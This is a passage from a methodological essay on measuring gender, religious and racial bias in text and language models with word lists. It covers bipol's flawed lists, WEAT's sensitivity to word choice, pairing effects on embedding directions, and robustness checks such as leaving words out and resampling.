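| Feminine | 0.85 |
| Personal | 0.84 |

The directions fit the stereotypes, but several of the values are close to 1, and 120 letters are not many.

They then collected more than 10,000 letters from ChatGPT and a smaller model called Alpaca, based on biographies in which they had swapped names and genders. The adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women included "warm", "emotional" and "stunning". Those for men included "respectful" and "reputable", but also "humble", "generous" and "kind", which hardly fit the stereotype of the assertive man. The researchers then ran WEAT only on words that fitted one of the nine lists. The results supported the stereotypes, but choosing the words this way made such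 a result more likely.

For agency, they used a program that classifies whole sentences. ChatGPT's letters for men had a larger share of agentic sentences than its letters for women, with a t-statistic of 10.5. The difference is almost certainly real, but a t-statistic divides a difference by its standard error, so it grows with the number of letters. If half of the 6,028 letters were for men, the difference was about 0.27 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

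*Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) used nine lists with the same names. In a first test with 16 messages per model, the odds ratio for agentic words was 4.0 for GPT-4o, 1.4 for Llama 3.3 and 4.2 for Mistral Large. These ratios are higher than the 1.18 for reference letters, but they come from very few words. The value 1.14 occurs five times in the results table, which suggests that many of the lists had hardly any matches.

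Muthukumarana and colleagues had far more text. For each list, they took the logarithm of the rate in stories for sons divided by the rate in stories for daughters, and then subtracted the result for communion words from the result for agency words. This is equivalent to comparing the ratio of agency to communion words. Similar changes in that ratio can have different causes:

| Stories from | Agency words, sons compared with daughters | Communion words | Ratio of agency to communion |
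| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All models | +8.5% | −6.7% | +16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.9% | −6.4% | +8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +10.1% | +0.2% | +10% |

GPT-4.1 uses fewer warmth words in stories for sons, while Gemma uses more ambition words. The ratio alone doesn't distinguish these two patterns, though a parent might well care about the difference. According to the study, a ratio can also move in an unexpected direction. Words for morality were slightly more common in stories for sons, but words for immorality were 19% more common, so the ratio shifted away from morality.

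Percentages also need checking against the counts. Career words were 112% more common in stories for sons, by far the largest difference in the study. But the list from WEAT has just eight entries, so these words appeared only 320 times in nearly 12 million words, and three models never used any.

Comparing models by their raw rates would also be a mistake. In stories for daughters, agency words ranged from 17 per 1,000 words for one model to 46 for another, a difference that mostly reflects how the models write.

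Trait lists can also miss a difference when it lies in words that don't describe stereotyped traits. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real profiles, each combined with 40 names. Counts of agentic and communal words showed no consistent difference between women and men. The researchers then removed names and gendered word endings and trained a simple classifier on the remaining words. It identified the gender correctly for 83% of ChatGPT's résumés and 88% of Gemini's. The most useful word was "Fachkraft", a neutral term for a skilled worker, which the models used more for women. For men, ChatGPT preferred "Fachmann" or "Fachfrau", which mean the same but specify a gender.

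Some studies count group terms instead of traits. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* divides the numbers of masculine, feminine and neutral terms each by the total number of words, which gives three rates. The study tests whether switching off parts of a model changes the gender of the sentences it writes. A single score for men against women, m − f, would not be enough because it changes by the same amount whether "he" is replaced with "they" or deleted.

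Others classify sentences instead of counting words. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) examines student essays written with a model's help and uses a classifier to label each sentence as agentic or communal. The score is the average share of agentic sentences in essays about men minus the average share in essays about women.

Broad evaluations of language models have also used word lists. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* scores each word in its lists of adjectives and occupations, such as "mathematician", and averages the results into one score for each model. *CLEVA* (2023), an evaluation platform for Chinese models, adopted this score and the score for how often a model mentions each group. *FairLangProc* lets users apply both scores to their own lists. It is less clear whether large general evaluations still report such scores in 2026. Recent studies that rely on word counts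 are mostly detailed audits of one kind of text, such as bedtime stories, résumés or campaign messages.

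## Removing a disputed word or listing it for both groups

Alkhaled and colleagues call "love", "old", "favorite" and "significant" highly subjective, but all four are on bipol's list of female words. They say a user can delete such words or add them to the male list too, and that either way the words "cancel out from influencing bipol". Deleting them does remove their influence, but words listed for both groups still affect the score because they add to the total number of listed words, and a larger total makes a text look more balanced.

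### What is on bipol's gender lists

Bipol has 76 female and 46 male terms, which Alkhaled and colleagues adapted from Merriam-Webster's thesaurus entries for "female" and "male". A thesaurus suggests words that could replace another word in some sentence, even if the two don't have the same meaning. The female list therefore includes "skirt" and "doll", both old slang for a woman, and "spouse", "partner" and "mate", which can refer to anyone. The male list includes "cat", "buck" and "jack". It also includes "tomboyish", "hoydenish" and "amazonian", which normally describe girls or women. They may be there because a thesaurus groups them with "masculine".

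Some obvious words seem to be missing from the published word counts. They include "wife", "girlfriend" and "Mrs" but not "husband", "boyfriend" or "Mr", and they include neither "mother" nor "father".

"Old", "significant", "soul" and "mate" all look like pieces of phrases. "Soul" and "mate" are next to each other on the female list, so someone probably split "soul mate" at the space. Merriam-Webster lists "old lady" among words related to "wife", so "old" could have come from the same kind of split.

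Most of the odd entries are too rare to matter, but "old" and "love" are common. In the texts that one classifier labelled as biased, they were the third and fourth most frequent words on the female list, after "she" and "her". The four disputed words accounted for 1,185 of the 5,559 female matches, or 21%.

### The effect on the score

Suppose a text has m undisputed male words, f undisputed female words and k disputed words, and the disputed words are all on the female list. The normalised difference is

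- |m − f − k| / (m + f + k) with the lists as published
- |m − f| / (m + f) if we delete the disputed words
- |m − f| / (m + f + 2k) if we list them for both groups.

Listing a disputed word for both groups adds one to the male count and one to the female count each time the word appears. The difference between the counts stays the same, but the total grows by two. The score therefore equals the score after deletion multiplied by (m + f) / (m + f + 2k), where m and f are the male and female counts without the disputed words and k is the number of times disputed words appear. The score is closer to zero than after deletion whenever the text contains disputed words and the other words are not balanced.

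For example, a text with nine uses of "he" and one of "she" scores 8/10 = 0.8 if "old" is on neither list. If "old" is on both lists and appears ten times, the score is 8/30 = 0.27. A report on old houses would look far less biased than a report on new houses that mentions the same people.

Two papers report counts for the listed words, so we can work out the effect on real data. Alkhaled and colleagues give counts for the test set of their own bias dataset, which consists mostly of online comments. A follow-up paper, *Bipol: Multi-axes Evaluation of Bias with Explainability in Benchmark Datasets* (Adewumi, Södergren and colleagues, 2023), gives them for BoolQ, a set of encyclopedia passages with yes-or-no questions. Both papers count words only in texts that a classifier had labelled as biased. The last column of the table gives the scores for an invented sentence, "He said the old house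 needs love".

| Disputed words | Test set | BoolQ | Invented sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the female list | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 (leans female) |
| Deleted | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| On both lists | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

All the other scores lean male. The test set has 10,308 male and 5,559 female matches, which gives a score of 4,749 / 15,867 = 0.30. Without the disputed words, the female matches drop to 4,374 and the score rises to 5,934 / 14,682 = 0.40. With the words on both lists, it is 5,934 / 17,052 = 0.35. Counting the disputed words as female hid part of the male skew, because each use of one, as in "old house", offset a male match such as "he". BoolQ shows a smaller change because only 8 of its 226 matches were disputed words.

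The only person in the invented sentence is a man, but the sentence leans female when scored with the published lists. Deleting "old" and "love" from the lists leaves "he" as the only listed word and gives the maximum score of 1. Putting both words on both lists gives three male matches and two female ones, for a score of 1/5.

If a text leans male even with the disputed words on the female list, the score with those words on both lists always falls between the score with the published lists and the score after deletion, as in the first two columns. In texts that lean female, deletion usually lowers the score. For example, a text with four male, six female and two disputed words scores 0.33 with the published lists, 0.20 after deletion and 0.14 with the disputed words on both lists.

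Deleting doubtful words from only one list could itself create a skew. The male list also has doubtful words, such as "fellow", "joe", "cat", "buck" and "jack", with 276 matches in the test set. If we delete these as well, the score is 0.39. If we keep only words that by definition refer to a woman, girl, man or boy, about 4,070 female and 9,960 male matches remain, and the score is 0.42. The result of about 0.40 therefore does not depend on deleting doubtful words from the female list alone.

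### Pooled counts and averages over texts

These calculations pool all the words in a collection, whereas bipol scores each text and averages the results. We would need the texts to calculate how the average would change. For the classifier behind the test-set counts, the average imbalance was already 0.923, so deleting words could raise it by at most 0.077.

Because scores are averages, the choice between the two methods matters most for texts whose only listed words are disputed. "I love this old town" scores 1 with the published lists. If "love" and "old" are on both lists, it scores 0, as if it mentioned women and men equally. Deleting both words leaves the sentence with no gender score, which is the right result because it doesn't mention women or men.

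Suppose a collection has eight texts whose only listed word is "he" and two whose only listed word is "old". With the published lists, the average score is 1, although two of the ten texts contain no information about gender. Deleting "old" from the lists leaves only the eight "he" texts with a score, so the average is still 1. Putting "old" on both lists gives the other two texts a score of 0, as if they were balanced, and lowers the average to 0.8.

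Deleting words also leaves fewer listed words per text, which raises the score expected by chance. A drop from four matches to two, for example, raises it from 0.375 to 0.5, even if the deleted words favoured neither group. This effect is negligible for the pooled test set, which has thousands of matches, but it can be large for short comments.

### When balancing the words raises the bias score

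If the average imbalance is exactly 0, the bipol score is the share of texts that the classifier labels as biased. Removing a disputed word or listing it for both groups can trigger this exception.

Suppose the classifier calls 10 of 100 texts biased, and each of the ten contains "he", "she" and "old" once. With "old" wrongly on the female list, each text has an imbalance of 1/3, so the bipol score is 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.033. Deleting "old" or adding it to the male list corrects the mistake and lowers the imbalance to 0, but it triples the score to 0.1. If just one of the ten texts contained a second "he", the score after deleting "old" would be 0.003 instead of 0.1.

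A large collection will nearly always have at least one unbalanced text, but some published bipol scores are based on very few texts. *Data Bias According to Bipol* (Pagliai, van Boven and colleagues, 2024) scored datasets in five languages, usually using only the first 1,000 texts of each. In an Italian reading-comprehension dataset, the classifier called 1.4% of the texts biased. Their imbalance was 0, so the bipol score was simply that share, 0.014. In a dataset of German news articles, the share was 4.9% and the imbalance was 0.502, so the score was 0.025. If the German articles had been perfectly balanced, their score would have been 0.049, about twice as high.

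The exception can also give two different results the same score. The English reading-comprehension dataset that scored 0.002 without any imbalance was also scored with another classifier. That classifier labeled twice as many texts as biased (0.4%), and the imbalance was 0.587, but the score was again 0.002.

A zero can also mean that the program found no listed words. It would be better to give the share and the imbalance separately, along with the number of texts that contained listed words. If none did, the imbalance is unknown and should not count as 0.

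### Lists of unequal length and missing counterparts

Removing a few disputed words doesn't make two lists comparable. Bipol has 465 terms for Muslims, 180 for Christians and 179 for Hindus. If a text used every term once, it would score (465 − 180) / 824 = 0.35 and lean towards Muslims, only because their list is longer.

The number of entries in a list is a poor guide to how many words it will find. The Muslim list begins with transliterated Arabic terms such as "'Abd" and "'Adhan", most of them rare in English. Pagliai and colleagues removed special characters from texts before scoring them, so a term that starts with an apostrophe will never match unless the program also removes those characters from the list. But "AH", which marks years in the Islamic calendar, will match the interjection "ah" if the program ignores capitals.

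The religious lists also don't seem to measure prejudice. Alkhaled and colleagues cite Wikipedia's list of religious slurs as a source, but the first ten Christian terms include "Advent", "Amen" and "Anno Domini", so a text could have a high count simply because it is about theology.

A researcher can compare lists by running each one on a reference collection whose coverage of the groups the researcher accepts as fair, instead of comparing the lists' lengths. If one list matches twice as many words there as another, the researcher can halve its counts in the texts under study. The researcher still has to judge what is fair when choosing the collection, but readers can see that choice and dispute it.

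Omitting one common counterpart can matter more than omitting dozens of rare words. Both published sets of counts for bipol lack "his", one of the two counterparts of "her", and cover only 44 male terms, although the list is supposed to have 46. Anyone using bipol should therefore check the released file for "his" and add it if it is missing.

We don't know how often "his" occurs in the test set. If it occurred half as often as "he", including it would add about 3,180 male matches and raise the score from 0.30 to 0.42. This change is slightly larger than the effect of deleting all four disputed words. With both corrections, the score would be 0.51.

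### Words that are already on two lists

Some words are already on two of bipol's lists, such as "Ann", which is on both English racial lists. The Swedish racial lists have only ten words each, and share three of them: "turk", "sosse" and "partysvenska". Pagliai and colleagues translate the last two as political slurs, so they have no obvious place on either list. Suppose a Swedish comment contains one slur for Black people and also calls two politicians "sosse". With "sosse" on both lists, the insults to the politicians lower the comment's racial bias score from 1 to 1/5.

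With three groups, a word on two lists may not cancel out in the difference, because bipol compares only the two groups with the highest counts. Suppose a text has two Christian, one Muslim and four Hindu terms, which gives a score of (4 − 2) / 7 = 0.29 and a lean towards Hindus. If it also uses "prayer" five times, and "prayer" is on the Christian and Muslim lists, the counts become seven, six and four. The score falls to (7 − 6) / 17 = 0.06, and the text now leans towards Christians. Adding "prayer" to all three lists would keep the Hindu lead, but the score would still be too low.

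The Swedish gender lists show that equal length isn't enough either. Pagliai and colleagues used 17 words for each gender, but the two lists don't match:

- The male list has the plural "män" (men), but the female list lacks "kvinnor" (women).
- The female list has three insults, and the male list has none.
- Two male words, "farbro" and "broson", are misspellings of "farbror" (uncle) and "brorson" (nephew), so they will not match correctly spelled text.
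- The male list has "man", which also means "one" or "you" in general statements. "Man ska äta grönsaker" means "you should eat vegetables", but the program counts it as a mention of a man.

The last problem is probably the worst, because this use of "man" is so common in Swedish that it could make almost any collection of Swedish text look male-biased.

### Correcting entries, weighting them or keeping strict pairs

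If a disputed word is part of a phrase, the researcher can list the whole phrase instead. Bipol's program can evidently match phrases, since it counted "better half" once in the test set. Replacing "old" with "old lady" and "significant" with "significant other" would remove most of the 694 false matches those two words probably caused. "Significant other" can also refer to a man, though, so it doesn't belong on the female list even as a whole phrase.

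Another option is to give a disputed word a weight w between 0 and 1, so that the score becomes

|m − f − wk| / (m + f + wk)

A weight of 1 gives the original score, and a weight of 0 is the same as deleting the word. With a weight of 0.5 for the four disputed words, the test set scores 0.35, almost the same as when they are on both lists.

The weight needs some justification, which a researcher could provide by reading 100 random uses of "miss" and setting the weight to 0.3 if 30 of them are titles. The total would then be about right for a large collection, but the count for each individual text would still be wrong, because every "miss" is either a title or not. Weights based on people's ratings have another drawback, because 20% of raters calling "old" feminine doesn't mean that one in five uses of "old" refers to a woman.

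Strict pairs avoid such judgements by allowing a word on the list only if its counterpart is there too. *Improving Gender-Related Fairness in Sentence Encoders* (Dolci, Azzalini and Tanelli, 2023) uses ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "her" and "his". The supplement to *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* describes how the researchers completed a longer list by looking for words without an obvious counterpart and adding what was missing, such as "schoolgirls" for "schoolboys" and "manhood" for "womanhood".

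Bipol's published counts include five clear pairs: "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", "girl" and "boy", "female" and "male", and "lady" and "gentleman". These pairs have 2,335 female and 7,668 male matches in the test set, which gives a score of 0.53. Adding "her" and "him" lowers the score to 0.41, because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", and "his" is missing. This one badly matched pair changes the score by more than the four disputed words did.

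A correct pair can also be lopsided. Dolci and colleagues pair "gal" with "guy", but in bipol's test set "guy" occurs 603 times and "gal" five times. People who say "guy" for a man usually say "girl" or "woman" for a woman, so this pair would make almost any collection of informal English look more male. Strict pairs work best with common words that people use in similar ways.

### Separate scores for group terms and attribute terms

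We can settle many disputes about a word by deciding what we are counting. "Nurse" is a bad group term for women because nurses can be men, but it can be a good attribute term in a study of stereotypes. When a list mixes group and attribute terms, people argue about whether "nurse" belongs on it because the list has two purposes.

Dolci and colleagues use group terms to find the direction in a word embedding that corresponds to gender, but leave those terms out when they score a sentence. For every other word, they measure how closely it aligns with that direction and multiply the result by the word's importance in the sentence. They add up these values separately for words that lean female and words that lean male, so a feminine stereotype and a masculine one in the same sentence do not cancel out.

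They leave out group terms because "mother" is supposed to be female and would add a fixed amount to the score that could hide the stereotype. In one program that represents sentences as numbers, "Someone is a nurse" had an overall gender signal of 0.182, so "nurse" carries a clear gender signal without any group term. But changing "My mother is there" to "My mother is a nurse" raised the signal only from 0.289 to 0.299.

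This approach still needs a list of group terms. Dolci and colleagues used 6,562, of which 5,765 were first names. If a group term is missing from the list, the program treats it as a biased word. The choice of pairs for the gender direction mattered less, since a direction based on 50 pairs was very close to the one based on ten (cosine above 0.93).

A simple word count can follow the same principle. LangFair, a software package from the American company CVS Health, has separate lists for gender words, adjectives and professions (*langfair.constants.word_lists*). A user can count the gender words to see whom a text mentions, then check which adjectives and professions occur near them.

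### How to choose

The best treatment depends on why people object to the word:

- The entry is a mistake, such as "old" for "old lady". Correct it.
- The word can refer to anyone, like "spouse" or "partner". Put it on a separate neutral list, or delete it.
- The word names a trait or role, like "gentle" or "nurse". Move it to a list of attribute terms with its own score.
- The word has several meanings, like "miss" or "fellow". Read a sample of its uses and delete it if most of them have nothing to do with the group.
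- The word refers to one group by definition but also brings in another topic, like "housewife" or "matron". Keep it for counting mentions, but leave it out when measuring which other words go with women.

The last rule follows from Rekabsaz and colleagues' finding that "nurse" seemed female partly because of the word "matron", which refers to a position of responsibility as well as to a woman.

Dictionary definitions can settle some cases of disputed words. *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* used them to label words automatically. No definition of "old" or "significant" refers to women, so both words should come off the list.

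If none of the rules gives a clear answer, deleting the word is safest, because only deletion removes its influence on both the difference and the total. Listing a word for both groups is hard to recommend in any of these cases. For a word like "spouse", a neutral list records the mention of a person of unknown gender without counting that person twice.

The researcher should make these decisions before seeing any scores. Different choices gave scores from 0.30 to 0.53 on bipol's test set, so someone who wanted a low or high score could easily find a plausible reason for using the list that produced it.

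### Changing the text instead of the list

Putting "old" on both lists can lower a dataset's score, but it doesn't change the text that people read or train models on. Making the data more balanced requires changing the text.

A common method is to add a copy of each sentence with the genders swapped, so that "he is a doctor" also appears as "she is a doctor". Rekabsaz and colleagues tried this on the English Wikipedia, replacing every listed female word with its male counterpart and vice versa. They made one version of the collection with a random half of the new sentences added and one with all of them, trained new word embeddings on each, and measured how strongly occupations were associated with women or men.

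Adding half of the new sentences changed the scores of gender-neutral occupations by an average of 0.037 with cosines and 0.044 with direct associations. Adding the other half changed them by only another 0.012 and 0.016. The researchers also plotted ten occupations that had leaned clearly towards one gender at the start. With all the new sentences, all ten fell within the range they had defined as unbiased.

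A simple example shows why adding the first half of the swapped sentences causes most of the change. Suppose "doctor" occurs once near female terms and four times near male ones, so the normalised difference is 3/5 = 0.6. Adding half of the swapped sentences brings the counts to 3 and 4.5 on average, and the difference falls to 0.2. Adding the rest makes both counts 5, so the difference is 0. The first half accounts for two thirds of the change in this example and about three quarters in the Wikipedia experiment, which used different scores.

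If a program uses the same word pairs to change the text and to score it, the counts will always be equal after a full swap, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the method has removed stereotypes. Swapping only the pronouns can make a doctor described as "gentle" female in one copy and male in the next, as intended, but words with no counterpart on the list stay unchanged. Swapping also produces false or absurd sentences. For example, "She gave birth in 1912" becomes "he gave birth in 1912", and a model may learn from that sentence.

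Dolci and colleagues used their score to find the most stereotyped sentences in a large collection of English sentence pairs, then either deleted them or added gender-swapped versions. They report that programs trained on the changed collections made fewer stereotypical associations and remained accurate on other language tasks. Changing only the most stereotyped sentences creates fewer absurd sentences than swapping everything, but the method depends on how well the score identifies stereotypes.

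A fully swapped collection is also a good test of a word list. Every group term now occurs as often as its counterpart, so any remaining imbalance must come from the list. Suppose we did this to bipol's test set, and every word except the four disputed ones had a counterpart. The male and female counts would both be m + f, and the disputed words would add another 2k to the female side. The score would be

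2k / (2m + 2f + 2k) = k / (m + f + k) = 1,185 / 15,867 = 0.07

with a lean towards women, although the text would mention women and men equally often.

The change would hardly affect the Bipol score itself, because a text with only "he" and its copy with only "she" both score 1. For example, WinoBias, a dataset of contrasting sentences, includes one in which a guard earns less "because he is lazy and careless" and another that differs only in having "she". One of the classifiers classified both sentences as biased. The average imbalance for WinoBias was between 0.944 and 1, depending on the classifier.

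## Testing how far the score depends on the chosen words

Changing bipol's gender lists altered the score of its test set, but the test set leaned male with every version of the lists. With other lists and texts, the direction can change too, and the only way to find out is to measure again with different words.

### Six lists of words for women

Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to compare how negatively book reviews portray women in different genres. They trained separate word embeddings on 197,000 Goodreads reviews of romance novels and 136,000 of history books and biographies. For other tests, they used 8,888 New York Times articles from the spring of 2016 and 28,472 Wikipedia articles.

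Removing a few texts from a collection can change the embeddings. To allow for this, they used bootstrapping. They drew texts at random from a collection, with repeats, until the sample was as large as the original, then trained new embeddings on the sample. They did this 20 times for each collection.

They then measured how close six published sets of "female" words were to a set of unpleasant words. All six gave similar results in the romance reviews, but the results varied widely in the history and biography reviews. Some sets therefore showed no clear difference between the genres and others showed a large one, so the scholar's conclusion would have depended on which set the scholar chose. The results also varied for embeddings trained on a huge collection of news from Google, so the small size of the review collections can't be the whole explanation.

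Part of the explanation is that the six sets don't all represent the same thing. Four consist largely of words like "woman", "she" and "sister". A fifth includes "nun", "heroine" and "businesswoman", which bring in religion, fiction and work. The sixth includes roles that people associate with women, such as "baker", "counselor", "nanny" and "socialite", rather than words for women. Even the four similar sets differ in whether they include pronouns.

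van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated these experiments at the University of Amsterdam. Antoniak and Mimno had published their word sets but not their code, so the Amsterdam group wrote all the code themselves and emailed Antoniak about missing details. They again found that closeness to the unpleasant words varied greatly between the female sets. They could not reproduce the vocabulary sizes the original paper gives for its collections, and for Wikipedia the official figure is much closer to theirs than to the original paper's.

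### How the words are paired

Some methods need word pairs such as "man" and "woman". The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracts one word's embedding from the other's in each pair, then finds the single direction that best fits all the differences. The explained variance is the share of the variation that this direction accounts for. It is close to 100% if every pair differs in the same way.

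Antoniak and Mimno kept the same words but shuffled how they were paired. With the original pairs, one direction clearly dominated in the New York Times articles, with words such as "herself", "she" and "pregnant" at one end and "himself", "his" and "baseball" at the other. After shuffling, no direction dominated, and "father" and "mother" ended up at the same end.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, one for gender and one for royalty:

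| Word | Gender | Royalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| man | 1 | 0 |
| woman | −1 | 0 |
| king | 1 | 3 |
| queen | −1 | 3 |

"Man" minus "woman" is (2, 0), and so is "king" minus "queen", so gender explains all the variation. If we pair "man" with "queen" and "king" with "woman" instead, the differences are (2, −3) and (2, 3). Adding the squares of each coordinate gives 8 for gender and 18 for royalty. The best-fitting direction is now royalty, which explains 18/26 = 69% of the variation, although the words are the same.

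The example also shows that a high explained variance doesn't prove that a method has found the right direction. Similarly, when Antoniak and Mimno shuffled pairs of words for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", the shuffled pairs explained more of the variance than the original ones. Shuffling made no significant difference for lists of names, which have no natural partners. Van der Togt and colleagues confirmed that the original pairs usually work better than shuffled ones.

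Word counts and WEAT avoid this problem because they use the total or the average of each list. In the example, the average of the male words minus the average of the female words is (2, 0) no matter how we pair the words.

### Lists that are too alike

To study the effect of similarity, Antoniak and Mimno generated many artificial sets, each made up of a random word and its four closest neighbours, such as "mile", "miles", "yards", "yard" and "feet". They compared the sets in pairs. For nouns of similar frequency in the Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the similarity of the two sets and the explained variance was −0.67. Similarity accounted for about 45% of the differences in explained variance (0.67² = 0.45).

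This makes sense, because subtracting two nearly identical sets removes most of what their words have in common. The remainder is mostly the peculiarities of individual words, which point in all directions.

They also calculated a measure called coherence. A program ranks the whole vocabulary along the direction that is supposed to separate two sets, and compares the average ranks of the sets. The result runs from 0 (the sets have the same average rank) to 1 (they are as far apart as possible). Published sets did very differently on the Wikipedia articles:

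| First set | Second set | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sister, mother, aunt, ... | brother, father, uncle, ... | 0.909 |
| countrywoman, sororal, witches, ... | countryman, fraternal, wizards, ... | 0.375 |
| surnames for Black Americans | surnames for white Americans | 0.050 |

The word lists in the first two rows are both meant to compare women with men, but the rare words in the second row separate the two groups much less well. The surname lists are almost identical, so the method has very little to separate.

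The reproduction by van der Togt and colleagues only partly confirmed these results. Similar sets had lower coherence in all four collections, but they had lower explained variance only in the Wikipedia and New York Times articles. In both collections of book reviews, the relationship between similarity and explained variance was almost absent or slightly positive, although the original paper mentions similar trends in its other collections. It seems safe to say that similar sets are hard to separate, but that explained variance does not reliably detect the problem.

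### Frequency, part of speech and number of words

A rare word's embedding depends on few sentences. Antoniak and Mimno trained each word's embedding on the five words on either side of it, so the embedding of a word that occurs ten times is based on at most 100 neighbouring words. If a few of those sentences are missing from a sample, the embedding can shift a lot. They cite research by Brunet and colleagues (2019), who changed the training texts and found larger effects on bias scores when the listed words were rare.

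Words that never occur in a collection drop out of the list. A published list of 20 words may have 18 left in one collection and 11 in another, so two scores that seem to use the same list may be based on different words.

Part of speech matters because different kinds of words carry different information. Sedoc and Ungar (2019) found that names and pronouns can give different directions, and that a direction meant to capture gender sometimes captured age. First names go in and out of fashion, so "Mildred" and "Kevin" differ in generation as well as gender.

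The choice of attribute terms can also distort the score. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, measured how strongly about 100,000 English words and phrases lean male or female in 12 language models. Even with words for people excluded, verbs and adverbs leaned male on average, while nouns for physical things leaned female. If one attribute list consists mostly of verbs and the other of such nouns, their scores can differ for that reason alone.

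Kozlowski and colleagues (2019) found small improvements when they used more word pairs. If the pairs' errors are unrelated, averaging five pairs reduces the error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Adding "mum" to a list that already has "mom" hardly helps, because the two words have nearly the same errors.

### How word choice can steer a WEAT result

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) argued in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that WEAT works properly only if the paired group terms occur about equally often, and that someone can get a particular result by choosing which words to test.

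This happens because WEAT measures closeness with the cosine. To calculate the cosine, we multiply the matching numbers of two embeddings, add up the products and divide by the lengths of both embeddings. The sum, called the inner product, roughly reflects how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. The length of an embedding depends partly on how often the word occurs, so dividing by it can turn a difference in frequency into an apparent difference in association.

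Suppose "door" has an inner product of 4 with both "he" and "she", and "curtain" has an inner product of 2 with both, so neither word is more strongly associated with one gender. The embeddings of "door" and "curtain" both have a length of 4, "he" has a length of 2 and "she" has a length of 2.5. The table gives the cosines, including those for "lady", another female term with the same inner products as "she" but a length of 1.6.

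| | he | she | lady | he − she | he − lady |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| door | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.10 | −0.13 |
| curtain | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.05 | −0.06 |

"Door" seems more male than "curtain" when the female term is "she", but more female when it is "lady". A researcher could therefore get either result by choosing the right word. The effect size would not show how small the difference is, because it always takes its maximum value of 1.41 when each list has only one word.

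Topics offer another way to steer a result. "Uniform" is probably closer to "policeman" than to "housewife", but closer to "schoolgirl" than to "grandfather".

Changing the word pair can reverse the result. Guilbeault and Desikan asked whether masculine words are more abstract, using people's ratings of how concrete each word is. They built a gender direction from pairs of male and female terms and correlated each word's position on it with its rating. A negative correlation means that masculine words are more abstract. For 23,758 Dutch words, the pair "heer" and "dame" (gentleman and lady) gave −0.38, while "man" and "vrouw" (man and woman) gave 0.24. Both correlations are far larger in size than chance could produce with so many words.

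Guilbeault and Desikan chose the five Dutch pairs in their main analysis before they saw any results, and published the pairs that contradicted that analysis.

### Leaving out one word

The easiest test is to leave out one word at a time and recalculate the score. For a score based on word counts, this requires only the published totals. The table gives the normalised difference for bipol's test set, in which Alkhaled and colleagues counted 10,308 male and 5,559 female words.

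| Word left out | List | Matches | Score | Leans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | – | – | 0.30 | male |
| gal | female | 5 | 0.30 | male |
| woman | female | 407 | 0.33 | male |
| guy | male | 603 | 0.27 | male |
| old | female | 656 | 0.36 | male |
| he | male | 6,361 | 0.17 | female |

Without "he", only 3,947 male words remain, so the score becomes (5,559 − 3,947) / (5,559 + 3,947) = 0.17 and the collection leans female. Leaving out "she" or "her" would move the score in the other direction, and by more than leaving out "old" does, because both are more common.

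There is a simple rule for which words can do this. Let S be the score and p the share of all matches that come from one word on the leading list. Without that word, the score is

(S − p) / (1 − p)

so the direction reverses if p is larger than S. "He" accounts for 40% of all matches, which is more than 0.30. "Guy" accounts for 4%, so it can't reverse the result.

The last row doesn't mean that the collection leans female, since nobody would deliberately list "she" without "he". For pronouns and other clear pairs, leaving out both words together is fairer. But lists do sometimes omit one word of a pair by accident, as the missing "his" in bipol's counts shows.

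When a score is based on word counts, a word matters in proportion to how often it occurs, so one common word can decide the result. WEAT, which uses embeddings, gives every word on a list the same weight, so a rare word with an unreliable embedding can distort the score as much as a common word can.

### Using a second list and resampling the words

Leaving words out of a list can't reveal a problem that all its words share. To detect such a problem, the researcher needs a second list for the same concept, preferably by someone who did not start from the first. Independent lists are hard to find. Two of the six female sets above come from widely copied early embedding papers, and both contain "woman" and "girl". If they give the same result, some of the agreement comes from the shared words.

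Jentzsch and Turan used three sets of word pairs in their study of film reviews: 5 pairs of pronouns, 17 pairs of mostly family words and 341 pairs of all kinds. They expected their results to depend heavily on which set they used. But the largest set includes the smaller ones, so comparing them shows the effect of lengthening a list and can't show whether separate lists agree. Of their 63 classifiers, 41 favoured the male versions of reviews and 16 the female versions. The classifiers also differed in language model and training data, so the choice of words can't be the only reason for this difference.

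The third test applies the bootstrap to words as well as texts. The program draws texts at random, and also draws words from the list, with repeats, until it has as many words as the original list. It calculates the score for each combination of drawn texts and drawn words. The spread of these scores reflects the uncertainty from both the choice of texts and the choice of words.

The choice of word pairs can shift a correlation well outside its confidence interval. For the Dutch words, the correlation with all five pairs was −0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to −0.26. This interval reflects only chance variation in which Dutch words people rated, with the pairs held fixed. When Guilbeault and Desikan left out one pair at a time, the correlation ranged from −0.34 to −0.15, a range about eight times as wide as the interval.

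Resampling suits attribute terms best. A list like "ambitious", "assertive" and "competitive" is a sample of the many words the researcher could have chosen, so it makes sense to test how the score changes with another sample. Pronouns are not sampled from a larger set in this way, so it is better to keep them in every draw and resample only the other terms. If we resampled all 44 male terms in bipol's counts, "he" would be missing from about 36% of the draws, and the score would vary mainly for that reason.

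Finally, the researcher should publish the full range of scores next to the main score, for example "−0.27, and between −0.34 and −0.15 with one pair left out". If the study compares texts, the range should describe the difference between their scores, because one newspaper can always score higher than another even if both scores change with every change of list.

### Results that held and results that did not

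Guilbeault and Desikan repeated their analysis in nine languages besides English. In Persian, the correlation for all 2,924 words was −0.19. It stayed between −0.19 and −0.23 when they removed either words with gendered parts or the 5% or 10% of words with the most extreme gender scores.

These figures are reassuring, but the test is fairly easy to pass. It removes at most a tenth of the words whose abstractness is in question and doesn't touch the five pairs that define gender. If the pattern runs through the vocabulary, losing a few hundred words will hardly matter. Losing one pair out of five is a harder test:

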